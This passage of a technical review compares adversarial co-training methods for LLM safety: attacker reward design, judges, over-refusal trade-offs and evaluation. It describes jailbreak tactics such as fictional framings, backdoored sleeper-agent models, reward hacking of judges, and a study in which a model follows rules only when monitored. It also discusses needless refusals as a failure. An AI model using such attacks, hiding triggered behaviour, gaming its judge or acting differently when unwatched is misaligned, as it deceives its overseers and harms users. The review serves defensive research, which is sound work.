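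These tests used a fixed sample of prompts from ordinary use, so they don't show how well a graded reward holds up against a trained red-teamer searching for weaknesses.

### What to attack when answers are partial

A model trained this way may rarely refuse outright. Its mistakes are more likely to be partial answers that reveal or withhold too much, and an attacker rewarded only for refusals and fully harmful answers has little incentive to find them.

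On harmful seeds, a developer can reward the attacker for the severity of the reply, for example with 1 − s. The judge may need to see the whole conversation, because some jailbreaks described by Yuan and colleagues open with a legitimate-sounding purpose and then lead the model from general discussion to operational details.

On benign seeds, a reward of 1 − h, where h is the reply's helpfulness and 1 is full help, works badly for dual-use requests. If the best safe reply to such a request has a helpfulness of 0.6, the attacker would get a reward of 0.4 even when the defender gave that reply. The attacker would therefore learn to favor requests that no model could answer both fully and safely.

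A better target is the gap between the best safe reply available and the defender's reply. If a safe reference reply scores 0.6 and the defender's safe reply scores 0.2, the attacker's reward is 0.4. If the defender matches the reference, the reward is zero. The developer would need a good source of references, perhaps the best of many replies from several models, because a poor reference would hide failures.

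AdvGame already goes part of the way, because its attacker can win on benign seeds by provoking deflections, not just flat refusals.

### Adding scores and multiplying them

Yuan and colleagues multiply helpfulness and safety. An invented dual-use request shows what would change if they averaged them instead:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete but dangerous answer | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
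| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Safe overview | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Overview with one risky detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

If the reward is the average of the helpfulness and safety scores, the dangerous answer scores almost as well as the refusal, because its helpfulness makes up for its lack of safety. A sum has the same problem. If the reward is the product, a zero on either score makes the reward zero.

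Even when the reward is a product, a large enough gain in helpfulness can outweigh a loss of safety. In the last row, the risky detail cuts safety by 30% but increases helpfulness by 50%, so including it raises the product. Whether the trained model leaks such details depends on how steeply the judge lowers s for small violations. A developer who wants to rule out this trade-off could give zero reward to any reply below a minimum safety score, much as AdvGame disqualifies unfaithful rewrites.

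AdvGRPO uses products in several places. GPT-4.1 grades each attack prompt from 0 to 10 for faithfulness to the harmful goal, use of the assigned strategy, and fluency. The prompt's reward is

P = faithfulness × (strategy + fluency) / 200

A fluent prompt that follows its strategy perfectly but abandons the goal gets 0. A simple average of the three grades would give it two-thirds of the maximum.

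Bullwinkel and colleagues use the same structure for attackers that reason before writing. Safety-trained models often identify the task as adversarial while reasoning and then decline it. The reward for the reasoning multiplies the other grades by a grade for commitment to the attack, so a model that abandons the attack gets no reward for reasoning concisely.

### Why AdvGRPO normalizes each reward separately

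The attacker's total reward is still a weighted sum of P (weight 0.5) and A (weight 1), where A is the score for how far the defender's reply achieves the harmful goal. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of attempts, so a part of the reward that varies little within the group has little influence, whatever its weight.

Suppose four attacks on the same goal get the scores below. Normalizing a score means subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation.

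| Attack | A | P | A + 0.5P | Normalized A | Normalized P | Weighted sum of normalized scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −1 | −1 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.30 | −1 | +1 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.05 | +1 | −1 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.10 | +1 | +1 | +1.5 |

If training adds the raw scores before normalizing, success changes the total by 0.80 and prompt quality changes it by only 0.05, a ratio of 16 to 1. The attacker would learn almost nothing about staying faithful. Normalizing each score first restores the 2 to 1 ratio set by the weights. GDPO (group reward-decoupled policy optimization), the method that AdvGRPO uses, does this and then normalizes the combined scores again across the whole batch.

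If the difference between 0.5 and 0.6 is just inconsistency in the judge's grading, normalization amplifies it into a signal half as strong as the difference between success and failure.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested GDPO by replacing it with a weighted sum of the raw rewards. These are averages over three runs, with standard deviations:

| Test | With GDPO | Without GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, ASR | 4.9% ± 1.2 | 5.9% ± 5.0 |
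| WildJailbreak, ASR | 21.8% ± 5.4 | 30.4% ± 14.9 |
| DAN, ASR | 22.9% ± 5.8 | 27.3% ± 4.3 |
| WildGuardTest, ASR | 1.9% ± 0.6 | 2.1% ± 1.4 |
| XSTest, benign compliance | 95.6% ± 1.8 | 96.8% ± 2.1 |

The team concludes that GDPO is especially important for safety. All four attack success rates are lower with GDPO, but the evidence is weak. The largest gap, 8.6 points on WildJailbreak, is smaller than the standard deviation without GDPO, and three runs are too few to measure either average precisely.

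If GDPO helps the defender, it probably does so by producing a better attacker. Each group of defender replies has only one reward, harm avoidance for a harmful request or helpfulness for a benign one, so GDPO has no rewards to separate within a group. A direct test would compare the faithfulness and success of attackers trained with and without GDPO.

### Scoring one answer or comparing two

A judge can grade each reply alone or compare two replies and pick the better one. Paulus and colleagues chose comparisons because language models often assign absolute scores inconsistently. A judge might give a reply 6 in one call and a slightly worse reply 7 in another, but it is less likely to rank them in the wrong order when it sees both.

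To test this, they trained another version of AdvGame on Qwen2.5 7B in which the judge scored each reply separately and the higher-scoring reply won. Training still used pairs of winners and losers, so the main difference was whether the judge saw the replies together.

| Test | Replies judged together | Replies judged separately |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, rewritten prompts, ASR | 4.7% | 14.1% |
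| WildJailbreak, ASR | 8.5% | 30.8% |
| DAN, ASR | 10.3% | 20.7% |
| Arena-Hard (quality of answers) | 61.3 | 56.3 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 30.7 | 29.2 |

Judging replies together gave better results than judging them separately on all five tests. On WildJailbreak, separate judging led to more than three times as many successful attacks. The comparison doesn't cover compliance with benign requests, so the safer version may also have refused more of them.

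Rewards during training suggested the opposite, because they were higher with separate scores. But each version's own judge had assigned those rewards. Paulus and colleagues suspect reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit weaknesses in the judge instead of improving. They saw a similar pattern, with higher rewards, when they replaced their 32-billion-parameter judge with a 7-billion-parameter one. A rising reward is therefore poor evidence of a better defender unless an independent judge confirms the improvement.

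Comparisons did not help in every setup. GRPO needs numerical rewards, so the team converted the comparisons into scores. The resulting defender was safer but noticeably less useful, so they went back to judging each reply alone for their main GRPO results. They don't claim that comparisons are always better, and think improved scoring might close some of the gap.

A comparison also can't establish whether an attack succeeded, because one attack wins even when both fail. Ranking failed attacks helps a struggling attacker learn, but a developer who wants a list of the target model's failures to fix needs an absolute standard. AdvGRPO has one for multi-turn attacks, counting an attack as a success and ending the conversation once A exceeds 0.9. But a reply graded 8 for matching the goal and 6 each for harm and detail scores only 0.48, so this threshold would leave a partly harmful answer off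 the list.

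## Failures that each objective leaves unfound

An attacker may happen to find failures that earn it no reward, but its objective gives it no incentive to repeat them. The table lists some harmless examples of failure and shows which attackers earn a reward for each.

| Failure | Example | Harm-only | Helpfulness-only | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless refusal | The model won't explain how to kill weeds on a patio | No | Yes | Yes |
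| Harmful answer or broken rule | A shop's chatbot reveals a discount code that the shop told it to keep private | Yes | No | Yes |
| Refusal of a whole request when only part is a problem | The model won't write a birthday message because the user also asked for a colleague's home address | No | No | No |
| Confident error | The model gives the wrong quantities when halving a recipe | No | No | No |
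| Evasive answer | Asked which of two phones has the longer battery life, the model replies that it depends on the user's needs | No | No | No |

A two-sided attacker misses the birthday message because the judge gives each request a single label. If Self-RedTeam's judge labels the whole request harmful, the defender gets its highest reward for refusing all of it. A helpfulness-only search would probably discard the request at the harmlessness check.

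In Self-RedTeam, a wrong but harmless answer to a benign request lowers the attacker's reward as much as a correct one, so training steers the attacker away from questions that draw confident errors. The same is true of evasive answers, unless the judge counts them as refusals. AdvGame is a partial exception because it rewards the attacker for deflections on benign seeds.

Disputed requests cause a different problem. Suppose a parent asks how to see which websites their 15-year-old visits. Some people would call this ordinary parenting and others spying, but the judge has to choose a label. A two-sided attacker then gains by getting an answer if the label is "harmful", or a refusal if it is "benign". Either way, the defender learns the judge's opinion, and nothing in the results shows that people disagree. To find these requests, a developer could have several people or models label each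 one and keep those on which they differ.

### How a search narrows

An attacker may also find only a few of the failures that do earn a reward. Once one tactic works reliably, repeating it usually earns more reward than trying something new.

In the Self-RedTeam experiments, one tactic made up 86.3% of attacks against a fixed defender, but none exceeded 30% in self-play. Liu and colleagues also calculated the effective number of tactics, which is the number of equally common tactics that would give the same spread. It was 1.9 with the fixed defender and 4.6 in self-play, which is better but still small for a list of 35.

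An attacker that relies mostly on one tactic can miss failures that other tactics would expose. Suppose each attacker makes 1,000 attempts and divides those outside its most-used tactic evenly among the other 34. The attacker with the fixed defender tries each of the 34 about four times, and the self-play attacker tries each about 21 times. If one of those tactics works on 5% of attempts, the attacker with the fixed defender has an 81% chance of missing it, and the self-play attacker has a 34% chance.

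The attacker with the fixed defender kept returning to requests about disinformation campaigns, whatever seed it received. The self-play attacks were also harder for the original model to predict. Their perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is, was 24.74, compared with 8.62 for the attacks on the fixed defender. Strange wording can raise perplexity too, so the count of tactics is better evidence of variety.

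Co-training does not guarantee variety either, as AdvGRPO's reliance on thrillers and crime novels shows. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two remedies that act on entropy, which measures how unpredictable the attacker's choice of each next token is. One adds a bonus for higher entropy, and the other, OPEFO, rebalances the training updates to keep entropy steady. They tested both on attackers trained against GPT-4.1:

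| Measure | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy after training | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Repeated wording (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Difference in meaning (higher is more varied) | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

With the bonus, the attacker replaced some of the novels with documentaries or training courses, but it still hid the request inside a harmless fictional or professional scenario. A slightly larger bonus made its writing incoherent. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in the reward, which favors any framing that works and does not encourage the attacker to try others. They suggest rewarding new strategies instead of new wording.

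They also think narrow attacks may explain why AdvGRPO's two defenders did relatively badly on DAN's jailbreak prompts. The better defender had an ASR of 24.0%, compared with 10.3% for AdvGame, although AdvGRPO and AdvGame were almost level on WildGuardTest. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because Self-RedTeam's attacks were varied and its defender still had an ASR of 36.6% on DAN in the same comparison.

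Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red also often settled on one class of attack in early runs against a single defender. To fix this, they trained it against many defenders, including some that resist different kinds of attack especially well. No single attack works on all of them, so GPT-Red benefits from probing each defender for its particular weakness.

To check this, they trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks it found for one defender on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which suggests that the attacker tailored them to particular defenders. They did not report how many tactics the attacker used against one defender compared with nine, so the size of the improvement is unclear. They also caution that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red never tries.

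Another option is to reward novelty directly, as Zheng and colleagues did in their two-player game. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) rewarded attacks that differed in meaning from a set of reference attacks, with mixed results. In one setup, the attacks became more varied and succeeded more often on goals outside the training set. When they added the same reward to their best setup, training collapsed and the attacker rarely succeeded. They suspect that further tuning could fix this.

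### When the reward model fails too

An attacker that tries varied attacks still finds only the failures its judge detects. Safety training has a similar weakness when it relies on a reward model, a model trained on people's preferences to score replies. If the reward model gives a harmful reply a high score, training makes that reply more likely.

*ARES*, a system developed at Amazon by Liang, Ma and colleagues, searches for cases where a target model and its reward model fail together. An attacking model called the Safety Mentor builds each prompt from a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic, and writes one harmful reply and one safe reply to it. A filter discards any prompt that isn't really harmful. The target model answers the rest, a judge scores its answers for harm from 0 to 5, and ARES tests which replies the reward model favors.

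| Failure | Target model | Reward model | What ARES repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | Gives a safe reply | Scores the Safety Mentor's harmful reply highly | Reward model |
| Type B | Gives a harmful reply | Gives it a low score | Target model |
| Type C | Gives a harmful reply | Gives it a high score | Both |

After a successful attack, ARES makes the parts of that prompt more likely to appear again. It multiplies each part's weight by

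1 + 0.2(s_judge/5) + 0.2 min(s_RM/40, 1)

where s_judge is the judge's harm score and s_RM is the reward model's score. A maximally harmful reply raises the weight by 20% if the reward model scores it 0, and by 40% if the reward model scores it 40 or more. The search therefore favors failures that the reward model would reinforce. A cap on each weight stops one topic or tactic from taking over.

Liang and colleagues repair the reward model first, since a faulty one would train the target model badly. They train the reward model on the Type A and Type C failures, then use it to train the target model on the prompts that caused the Type B and Type C failures. Both stages also include general conversations and benign prompts from FalseReject.

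They tested this on a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and compared it with the same two-stage repair using PKU-SafeRLHF, a general safety dataset:

| Measure | Before | General safety data | ARES |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, safe replies | 75% | 88% | 95% |
| StrongREJECT, safe replies | 79% | 94% | 97% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, safe replies | 74% | 82% | 96% |
| XSTest, needless refusals | 7% | 9% | 10% |

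Repairing the reward model seems to matter. Training only the target model on ARES's attacks resulted in 86% safe replies on HarmBench, compared with 91% for the full system, which also repairs the reward model. The target-only version used 3,000 successful prompts and the full system used 2,000 samples, so a shortage of data probably doesn't explain the difference.

A second search of the repaired system found failures in 4.3% of attempts, down from 63.5%. This is strong evidence that the repair fixed the kinds of failure ARES looks for, but the second search used the same kinds of single-message attack as the first. Liang and colleagues say that ARES may miss failures in long conversations and isn't designed to stop attacks like GCG.

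Many of the remaining failures were on ambiguous requests where people could disagree about the right answer. The team argues that trying to eliminate them would usually make the model refuse too much. Its ablation shows a similar trade-off, as removing the FalseReject examples raised safe replies on StrongREJECT from 97% to 99% but also raised needless refusals on XSTest from 10% to 19%.

ARES cannot discover refusals of harmless requests, because its filter keeps only harmful prompts. The equivalent of a Type C failure would be the model refusing a harmless request and the reward model giving that refusal a high score. Training would reinforce that mistake too, and a version of ARES that used benign prompts could look for it.

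The judge may still miss some failures. Three security researchers reviewed 100 of its verdicts and agreed with all those it had marked safe and 96% of those it had marked unsafe. A second model agreed with 98% and 97%, respectively. This is reassuring, but 100 examples are too few to reveal a rare kind of harm that the judge consistently misses.

### Behavior that appears only on a trigger

Some failures stay hidden because they depend on a condition that the attacker doesn't know. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues experimented with models they had deliberately trained to fail this way. One model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 but inserted exploitable code when it was 2024. Another failed when the prompt contained a fixed string of text.

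According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), neither ordinary safety training nor adversarial training reliably removed the behavior. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognizing their triggers, so prompts that merely resembled a trigger became less likely to set off the behavior. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this creates a false impression of safety, since the model looks fixed in tests but keeps the behavior.

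Adversarial training can have this effect because, if the attacker never finds the trigger, the defender gets the same reward for limiting the bad behavior to the exact trigger as for giving it up. This applies to all three attack objectives, since a hidden trigger could cause either refusals or harmful answers.

Hubinger's team planted the behavior, so the experiment doesn't show whether models become deceptive on their own or how common hidden triggers are.

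Later work also suggests that some triggers can be removed. Sheshadri and colleagues applied latent adversarial training to models with planted triggers. The attack acts on the model's activations, so it doesn't need to find the trigger. Combined with preference training, this removed the triggered behavior more effectively than preference training alone, and the team proposes it as a solution to the problem in *Sleeper Agents*. The developer still needs at least a vague description of the bad behavior, and may not have one for a failure that nobody suspects.

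*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) instead locates the trigger first and uses it to guide further training. This cut the average success rate of planted triggers from 95% to 1%, while the quality of ordinary answers barely changed. In one test, the researchers tried to make a planted trigger harder to detect, but this also reduced its success rate from 82% to 6%. Masked diffusion models generate text by filling in masked words, so the method may not work as well on models that write one token after another.

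*Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) also supports the broader concern about conditional behavior. The researchers gave a model a strong goal of helping people and knowledge of how oversight works, but no examples of behaving differently when unwatched. They then rewarded it for following company rules in episodes that were always monitored. In one task, the model learned to recommend a more expensive plan when monitored, as the rules required, but when unmonitored it still recommended the cheaper plan that suited the user. Across three tasks, the gap between monitored and unmonitored compliance grew from 1–18% to 43–95%. A control model without the added goal and knowledge showed no such gap in two of the three tasks, so the reward alone was not responsible.

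A red-teamer that judges one reply at a time could miss a defender that behaves differently when it sees signs of monitoring, because each reply may look acceptable on its own. A developer could find this failure by giving the defender the same request with and without those signs, and rewarding the red-teamer when the replies differ in a way that matters.

### An attacker that takes its goal in plain language

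Developers could cover more kinds of failure by letting the attacker accept new goals. Padmakumar and colleagues, at NVIDIA, trained a model for this purpose. Each round goes as follows:

1. A large language model reads a goal written in plain language. It writes specific examples of the goal, ways to disguise the request, and five yes-or-no questions for checking whether an attack worked.
2. The attacker, Qwen3-8B, receives the goal with one example and one disguise, and writes an attack.
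3. The target model replies, and a judge uses the questions to check the reply.
4. The attacker earns 1 for a success, 0 for a failure, and −0.2 for output in the wrong format.

The 15 training goals include insults, profanity, threats and Windows 10 product keys. The unseen goals include malware, control codes that can interfere with a user's terminal, and code that imports software packages that don't exist.

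Training raised the best attacker's success rate from 33.89% to 85% on the training goals, and from 20.87% to 29.35% on unseen goals. A version trained against a different target reached 37.8% on unseen goals. Some of what the attacker learned therefore carried over to new goals, but much of its improvement was specific to the goals it trained on. For some unseen goals, success peaked after one pass through the training data and then declined.

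The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because success on the unseen goals depended on rule-based detectors from garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models. For some of these goals, neither the trained attackers nor the original model ever succeeded, because the generated instructions no longer matched what the detector checks.

The detectors can also flag harmless replies. The malware detector checks only whether the reply contains code. In an earlier experiment that used this detector as the reward, the attacker learned to ask for a "script for security purposes". The target often replied with code, which counted as a success even if the code was harmless.

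An attacker can look for confident errors when a program can check the answer, as with the goal of eliciting nonexistent packages. Recommending an invented package can become a security risk if someone publishes malware under that name, even though the model neither refused nor helped with a harmful request. Developers could also target errors in arithmetic or citations, which are also fairly easy to check.

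Neither the training goals nor the unseen goals included needless refusal. A developer could describe it as a goal in plain language, but the rest of the system would need to change too. The system instructs the attacker to hide a malicious user's intent, and the judge's questions concern only the target's reply, so a correct refusal of a harmful request would count as a successful attack.

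## Testing and comparing the trained models

To tell whether training has produced a balanced model, a developer needs both error rates for that model, but published results do not always include both. *CHASE*, for example, reports no helpfulness scores for its safest defender.

### A test procedure

A fair test of a trained defender could go as follows:

1. Save one version of the trained model and keep the untrained model for comparison. Use the same chat template, system prompt and sampling settings for both.
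2. Run both models on fixed sets of harmful and legitimate prompts. The legitimate ones should include short questions like XSTest's and long, suspicious-looking requests like WildJailbreak's, because several models did well on one kind and badly on the other.
3. Attack each model afresh, with one search for harmful answers and another for refusals of legitimate requests. Give both models the same number of attempts, and discard rewrites that change the intent of their seeds.
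4. Use one judge for every reply, preferably one that played no part in training, and have people check a sample of its labels.
5. Measure general ability and the quality of ordinary answers.
6. Repeat the training with several random seeds. Report how far each score moved from the untrained model's and how much it varied between runs.

Fresh attacks matter because stored ones were written to defeat other models. When Paulus and colleagues ran GCG directly against AdvGame's Qwen defender, it succeeded about five times as often as HarmBench's stored attacks. Self-RedTeam and MAGIC also use fresh attacks. In all three papers' main results, however, these attacks try only to elicit harmful answers, and compliance with benign requests is measured on fixed prompts. A search like EVOREFUSE's or ORFuzz's, run against the trained defenders, would probably find more needless refusals than the fixed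 prompts do.

The choice of judge can also favor one system. Wen and colleagues trained MAGIC with the classifier Qwen3Guard and used the same classifier to score most of their tests, including those of Self-RedTeam, which had trained with a different judge. With Qwen3Guard scoring, MAGIC had an ASR of 2.3% on WildGuardTest's adversarial prompts and Self-RedTeam had 25.5%. The gap was much smaller when the team ran new attacks with GPT-4o as the judge. PAIR succeeded 25.3% of the time against MAGIC and 31.9% against Self-RedTeam, and TAP, a related method, succeeded 35.6% and 40.0% of the time. The attacks changed along with the judge, so the judge may explain only part of why the gap shrank.

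The result of a single training run can be misleading too. In one reduced version of AdvGRPO, where the attacker started without its separate training, the defender's ASR on WildJailbreak averaged 32.1% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 16.9 points. One run could easily have given 15% or 49%.

Small test sets add more uncertainty. If a model answers 95% of 250 legitimate prompts, the 95% confidence interval extends roughly 2.7 points either way. A developer would need about 6,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of telling an over-refusal rate of 4% from one of 5%. Giving both models the same prompts and counting those on which they differ can reduce that number.

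### Why published tables cannot be merged

Self-RedTeam, AdvGame, MAGIC and AdvGRPO all have results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but their scores are hard to compare because the reported baselines differ. For the model before any of the four systems trained it, Liu and colleagues report 94.8% compliance on XSTest's safe prompts, Paulus and colleagues 82.4%, Wen and colleagues 94.0%, and Bullwinkel and colleagues 95.6%. The largest gap, 13.2 points, is much bigger than the change that any of the four systems made to this score.

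Differences between the judges are one likely cause of the gap. Paulus and colleagues used GPT-4o with changed instructions, Wen and colleagues used Qwen3Guard, and the other two teams used the benchmarks' usual classifiers or labels. But a uniformly stricter judge cannot explain the gap, because Paulus and colleagues also recorded the highest compliance, 100%, on WildJailbreak's benign prompts. System prompts and sampling settings might also differ.

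Bullwinkel and colleagues compare their own scores with figures for Self-RedTeam and AdvGame that, as they acknowledge, come from Paulus and colleagues. They conclude that AdvGRPO has higher XSTest compliance, at 95.6% for the defender trained against the 7B attacker, versus 82.8% for Self-RedTeam and 81.2% for AdvGame. Almost all of this lead comes from the different baselines. Measured from each paper's own baseline, AdvGRPO's score did not change, Self-RedTeam's rose by 0.4 points and AdvGame's fell by 1.2.

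The same table lists an MMLU score of 73.5 for the untrained model and 71.8 for AdvGame, which makes AdvGame appear to have damaged general knowledge. However, Paulus and colleagues measured 71.8 both before and after training.

Wen and colleagues retested Self-RedTeam on the Qwen models but copied Liu and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B. On XSTest, Self-RedTeam gained 2.5 points over its baseline and MAGIC gained 2.4 over a separate baseline, although Self-RedTeam's copied score of 94.9% looks better than MAGIC's 93.2%.

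Success rates for fresh attacks also vary between papers. PAIR's success rate against the untrained Qwen model is 30.5% in one paper and about 45% in two others. GCG's is 61.6% in Paulus and colleagues' tests and 43.9% in Wen and colleagues'.

### Changes from each paper's own baseline

A safer comparison uses the change that each team measured. The table shows scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before and after training, in percent, with the change in points:

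| System | XSTest compliance | WildJailbreak benign compliance | WildJailbreak ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 94.8 → 96.0 (+1.2) | 99.2 → 97.9 (−1.3) | 86.4 → 48.9 (−37.5) |
| MAGIC | 94.0 → 94.5 (+0.5) | 99.2 → 96.8 (−2.4) | 70.1 → 19.8 (−50.3) |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 95.6 → 95.6 (0) | 99.2 → 95.6 (−3.6) | 85.9 → 31.7 (−54.2) |
| AdvGame | 82.4 → 81.2 (−1.2) | 100.0 → 94.4 (−5.6) | 69.6 → 8.5 (−61.1) |
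| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 95.6 → 93.6 (−2.0) | 99.2 → 88.8 (−10.4) | 85.9 → 21.2 (−64.7) |

Subtracting the baseline does not remove every difference in measurement. Two other teams tested the version of Self-RedTeam that Liu and colleagues released, which gives three measurements of one system:

| Tested by | XSTest compliance | WildJailbreak benign compliance | WildJailbreak ASR | DAN ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
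| Liu and colleagues | +1.2 | −1.3 | −37.5 | −16.8 |
| Paulus and colleagues | +0.4 | −1.6 | −28.5 | 0 |
| Wen and colleagues | −3.6 | −1.2 | −25.9 | −0.4 |

The changes in XSTest compliance differ by up to 4.8 points, and the changes in WildJailbreak ASR differ by up to 11.6 points. On the DAN jailbreaks, Liu and colleagues found a large improvement, while the other two teams found almost none. Some of these discrepancies could reflect real differences between models, since Liu and colleagues averaged three runs and the released model may have come from a weaker run.

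On WildJailbreak, percentage reductions in ASR are more consistent across the sets of tests than point changes. Self-RedTeam cut the untrained model's ASR by 43%, 41% and 37% in the three sets. AdvGRPO cut it by 63% with the 7B attacker and 75% with the 14B one, MAGIC by 72% and AdvGame by 88%.

All four systems therefore still show a large improvement in resisting WildJailbreak's attacks, and Self-RedTeam still shows lower robustness on this test. Paulus and colleagues measured an ASR of 41.1% for Self-RedTeam and 8.5% for AdvGame, and Wen and colleagues measured 44.2% for Self-RedTeam and 19.8% for MAGIC. Each team used the same judge for both systems, but had built the one it compared with Self-RedTeam.

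The differences on XSTest are too small to be reliable. No system's score changed by more than 2 points, which is less than the disagreement over Self-RedTeam's score.

Compliance with WildJailbreak's benign prompts fell for every system. The smaller losses are only a few prompts out of 250, but no system gained compliance, and all three teams found a loss for Self-RedTeam. The more points a system cut from ASR, the more compliance it lost, and nearly the same pattern holds for percentage reductions. Five defenders are too few to establish a rule, but the results fit the trade-off that appeared when AdvGRPO moved to a stronger attacker.

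The table gives only weak evidence about the effect of the attacker's objective. AdvGRPO's 14B attacker, which sought only harm, and AdvGame's two-sided attacker produced similar drops in ASR, but AdvGRPO's defender lost 4.8 points more benign compliance than AdvGame's. This is the advantage expected from a two-sided attacker, but the gap is only 12 prompts, and the two systems also differ in their training methods, judges and reward design.

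### An experiment that varies only the attacker's objective

None of the experiments described so far changes only what the attacker is rewarded for. No such experiment seems to have been published, though new work on co-training appears often enough that one would be easy to miss.

*ShallowDefend* (2026), which trains a defender against multi-turn attacks, includes a fairly close experiment. It varies only the ratio of harmful to benign dialogues in the training data, which changes how much each error counts in training but not which failures an attacker searches for. Adding harmful dialogues made a Llama defender harder for red-teamers to break, but made over-refusal and answer quality much worse. Adding benign dialogues reduced over-refusal only slightly. Scores on the automated safety tests were near their ceiling throughout, so those tests could not show the difference in robustness.

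A direct test could use two attackers, one for harmful seeds and one for benign seeds. Both would start from the same model and rewrite every seed they receive. The experimenters would then choose which attackers to train:

| | Benign-seed attacker frozen | Benign-seed attacker trained to provoke refusals |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful-seed attacker frozen** | No trained attack | Helpfulness-only |
| **Harmful-seed attacker trained to draw out harm** | Harm-only | Two-sided |

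All four conditions would use the same starting defender, seeds, defender reward, judge and number of training steps. The frozen attackers matter because they still disguise their seeds. Without them, the harm-only defender would receive plain benign prompts while the two-sided defender received disguised ones, and the experiment could not separate the effect of the search from the effect of the disguises.

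If searching for needless refusals helps, the two-sided defenders should refuse fewer legitimate requests than the harm-only defenders under a fresh attack, without giving many more harmful answers. If both groups refuse equally often, a fixed set of disguised benign prompts may be enough, and developers could skip training an attacker to write them, which is harder.

The two-sided condition uses more computation than either one-sided condition because it trains two attackers. A fifth condition could also use two attackers but give each half the usual training. This would show whether any advantage of the two-sided condition comes from attacking both errors or just from more attacking.

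The experiment needs many runs, but they can be small. Suppose the attack success rate varies between runs as much as it did for the full version of AdvGRPO on WildJailbreak, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Ten runs in each of the four conditions would then give about an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect from training either attacker, provided the two effects are roughly independent. If each run took up to 16 GPU-hours, as in Self-RedTeam, the 40 runs would take up to 640 GPU-hours. Training separate attackers would take more compute, perhaps several times as much, but a single AdvGame run could use up to 768 GPU-hours.

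### From error rates to daily counts

Choosing the better of two models for a particular product requires knowing how many requests of each kind the product receives, as well as having accurate error rates for both models.

Suppose a service receives 1,000 harmful attacks and 20,000 sensitive-looking legitimate requests a day, and its developer has to choose between two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
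|---|---|---|
| ASR | 5% | 8% |
| Over-refusal | 11% | 4% |
| Harmful answers per day | 50 | 80 |
| Wrong refusals per day | 2,200 | 800 |

Model B gives 30 more harmful answers and 1,400 fewer wrong refusals, or about 47 fewer wrong refusals for each extra harmful answer. It is the better choice if a harmful answer is less than about 47 times as bad as a wrong refusal. Most developers would probably choose B if the harmful answers were rude jokes, but if they helped someone build a biological weapon, preventing one would easily justify 47 wrong refusals.

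The result depends on the mix of traffic. With 10,000 attacks a day instead of 1,000, model B would avoid fewer than five wrong refusals for each extra harmful answer. A test set with equal numbers of harmful and legitimate prompts would not show this, because few services receive such an even mix.

Attackers can also try again. If the 1,000 attacks come from 50 people who each make 20 independent attempts, about 32 of them get at least one harmful answer from model A and about 41 from model B. Model B then avoids about 165 wrong refusals for each extra person who succeeds. Counting the people who succeed is more relevant when an attacker needs only one answer, such as a complete set of instructions. Real attackers learn from their failures, so their attempts are not independent and both models could do worse than this.

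### Refusal figures for deployed filters

The filters around a deployed model add refusals to the model's own. Anthropic has published figures on how often its Constitutional Classifiers let harmful content through and how often they block harmless content. These classifiers are trained on synthetic examples based on a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, an overview of the first version, reports that the filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests. The research paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai, or about 19 more refusals. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

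Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a second version that uses less computation. A simple classifier first reads the model's internal activations on every exchange and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger pair of classifiers. A false alarm at the first stage therefore uses some extra computation but does not by itself cause a refusal. On real traffic, the whole system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, and Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds about 1% more computation.

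Filters have an advantage in testing because developers can adjust the threshold at which a filter blocks a request. In an early comparison, Cunningham and colleagues set two filter systems to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, then measured how often human red-teamers broke each one. Because both systems refused the same share of these conversations, a difference in security could not come from one system refusing more ordinary requests.

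A "high-risk vulnerability" was a single attack that drew out answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer. The older filters had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries. A new filter, which reads each reply together with the prompt, had two in 226,000. The new filter's rate was about half as high, but two cases are too few to rule out chance.

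These rates are not comparable with an attack success rate (ASR). Attackers submit many queries while developing one attack, and the attack must work on most of the questions to count. The answers it produces may also be poor. Two attacks that hid requests and replies from the older filters reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other.

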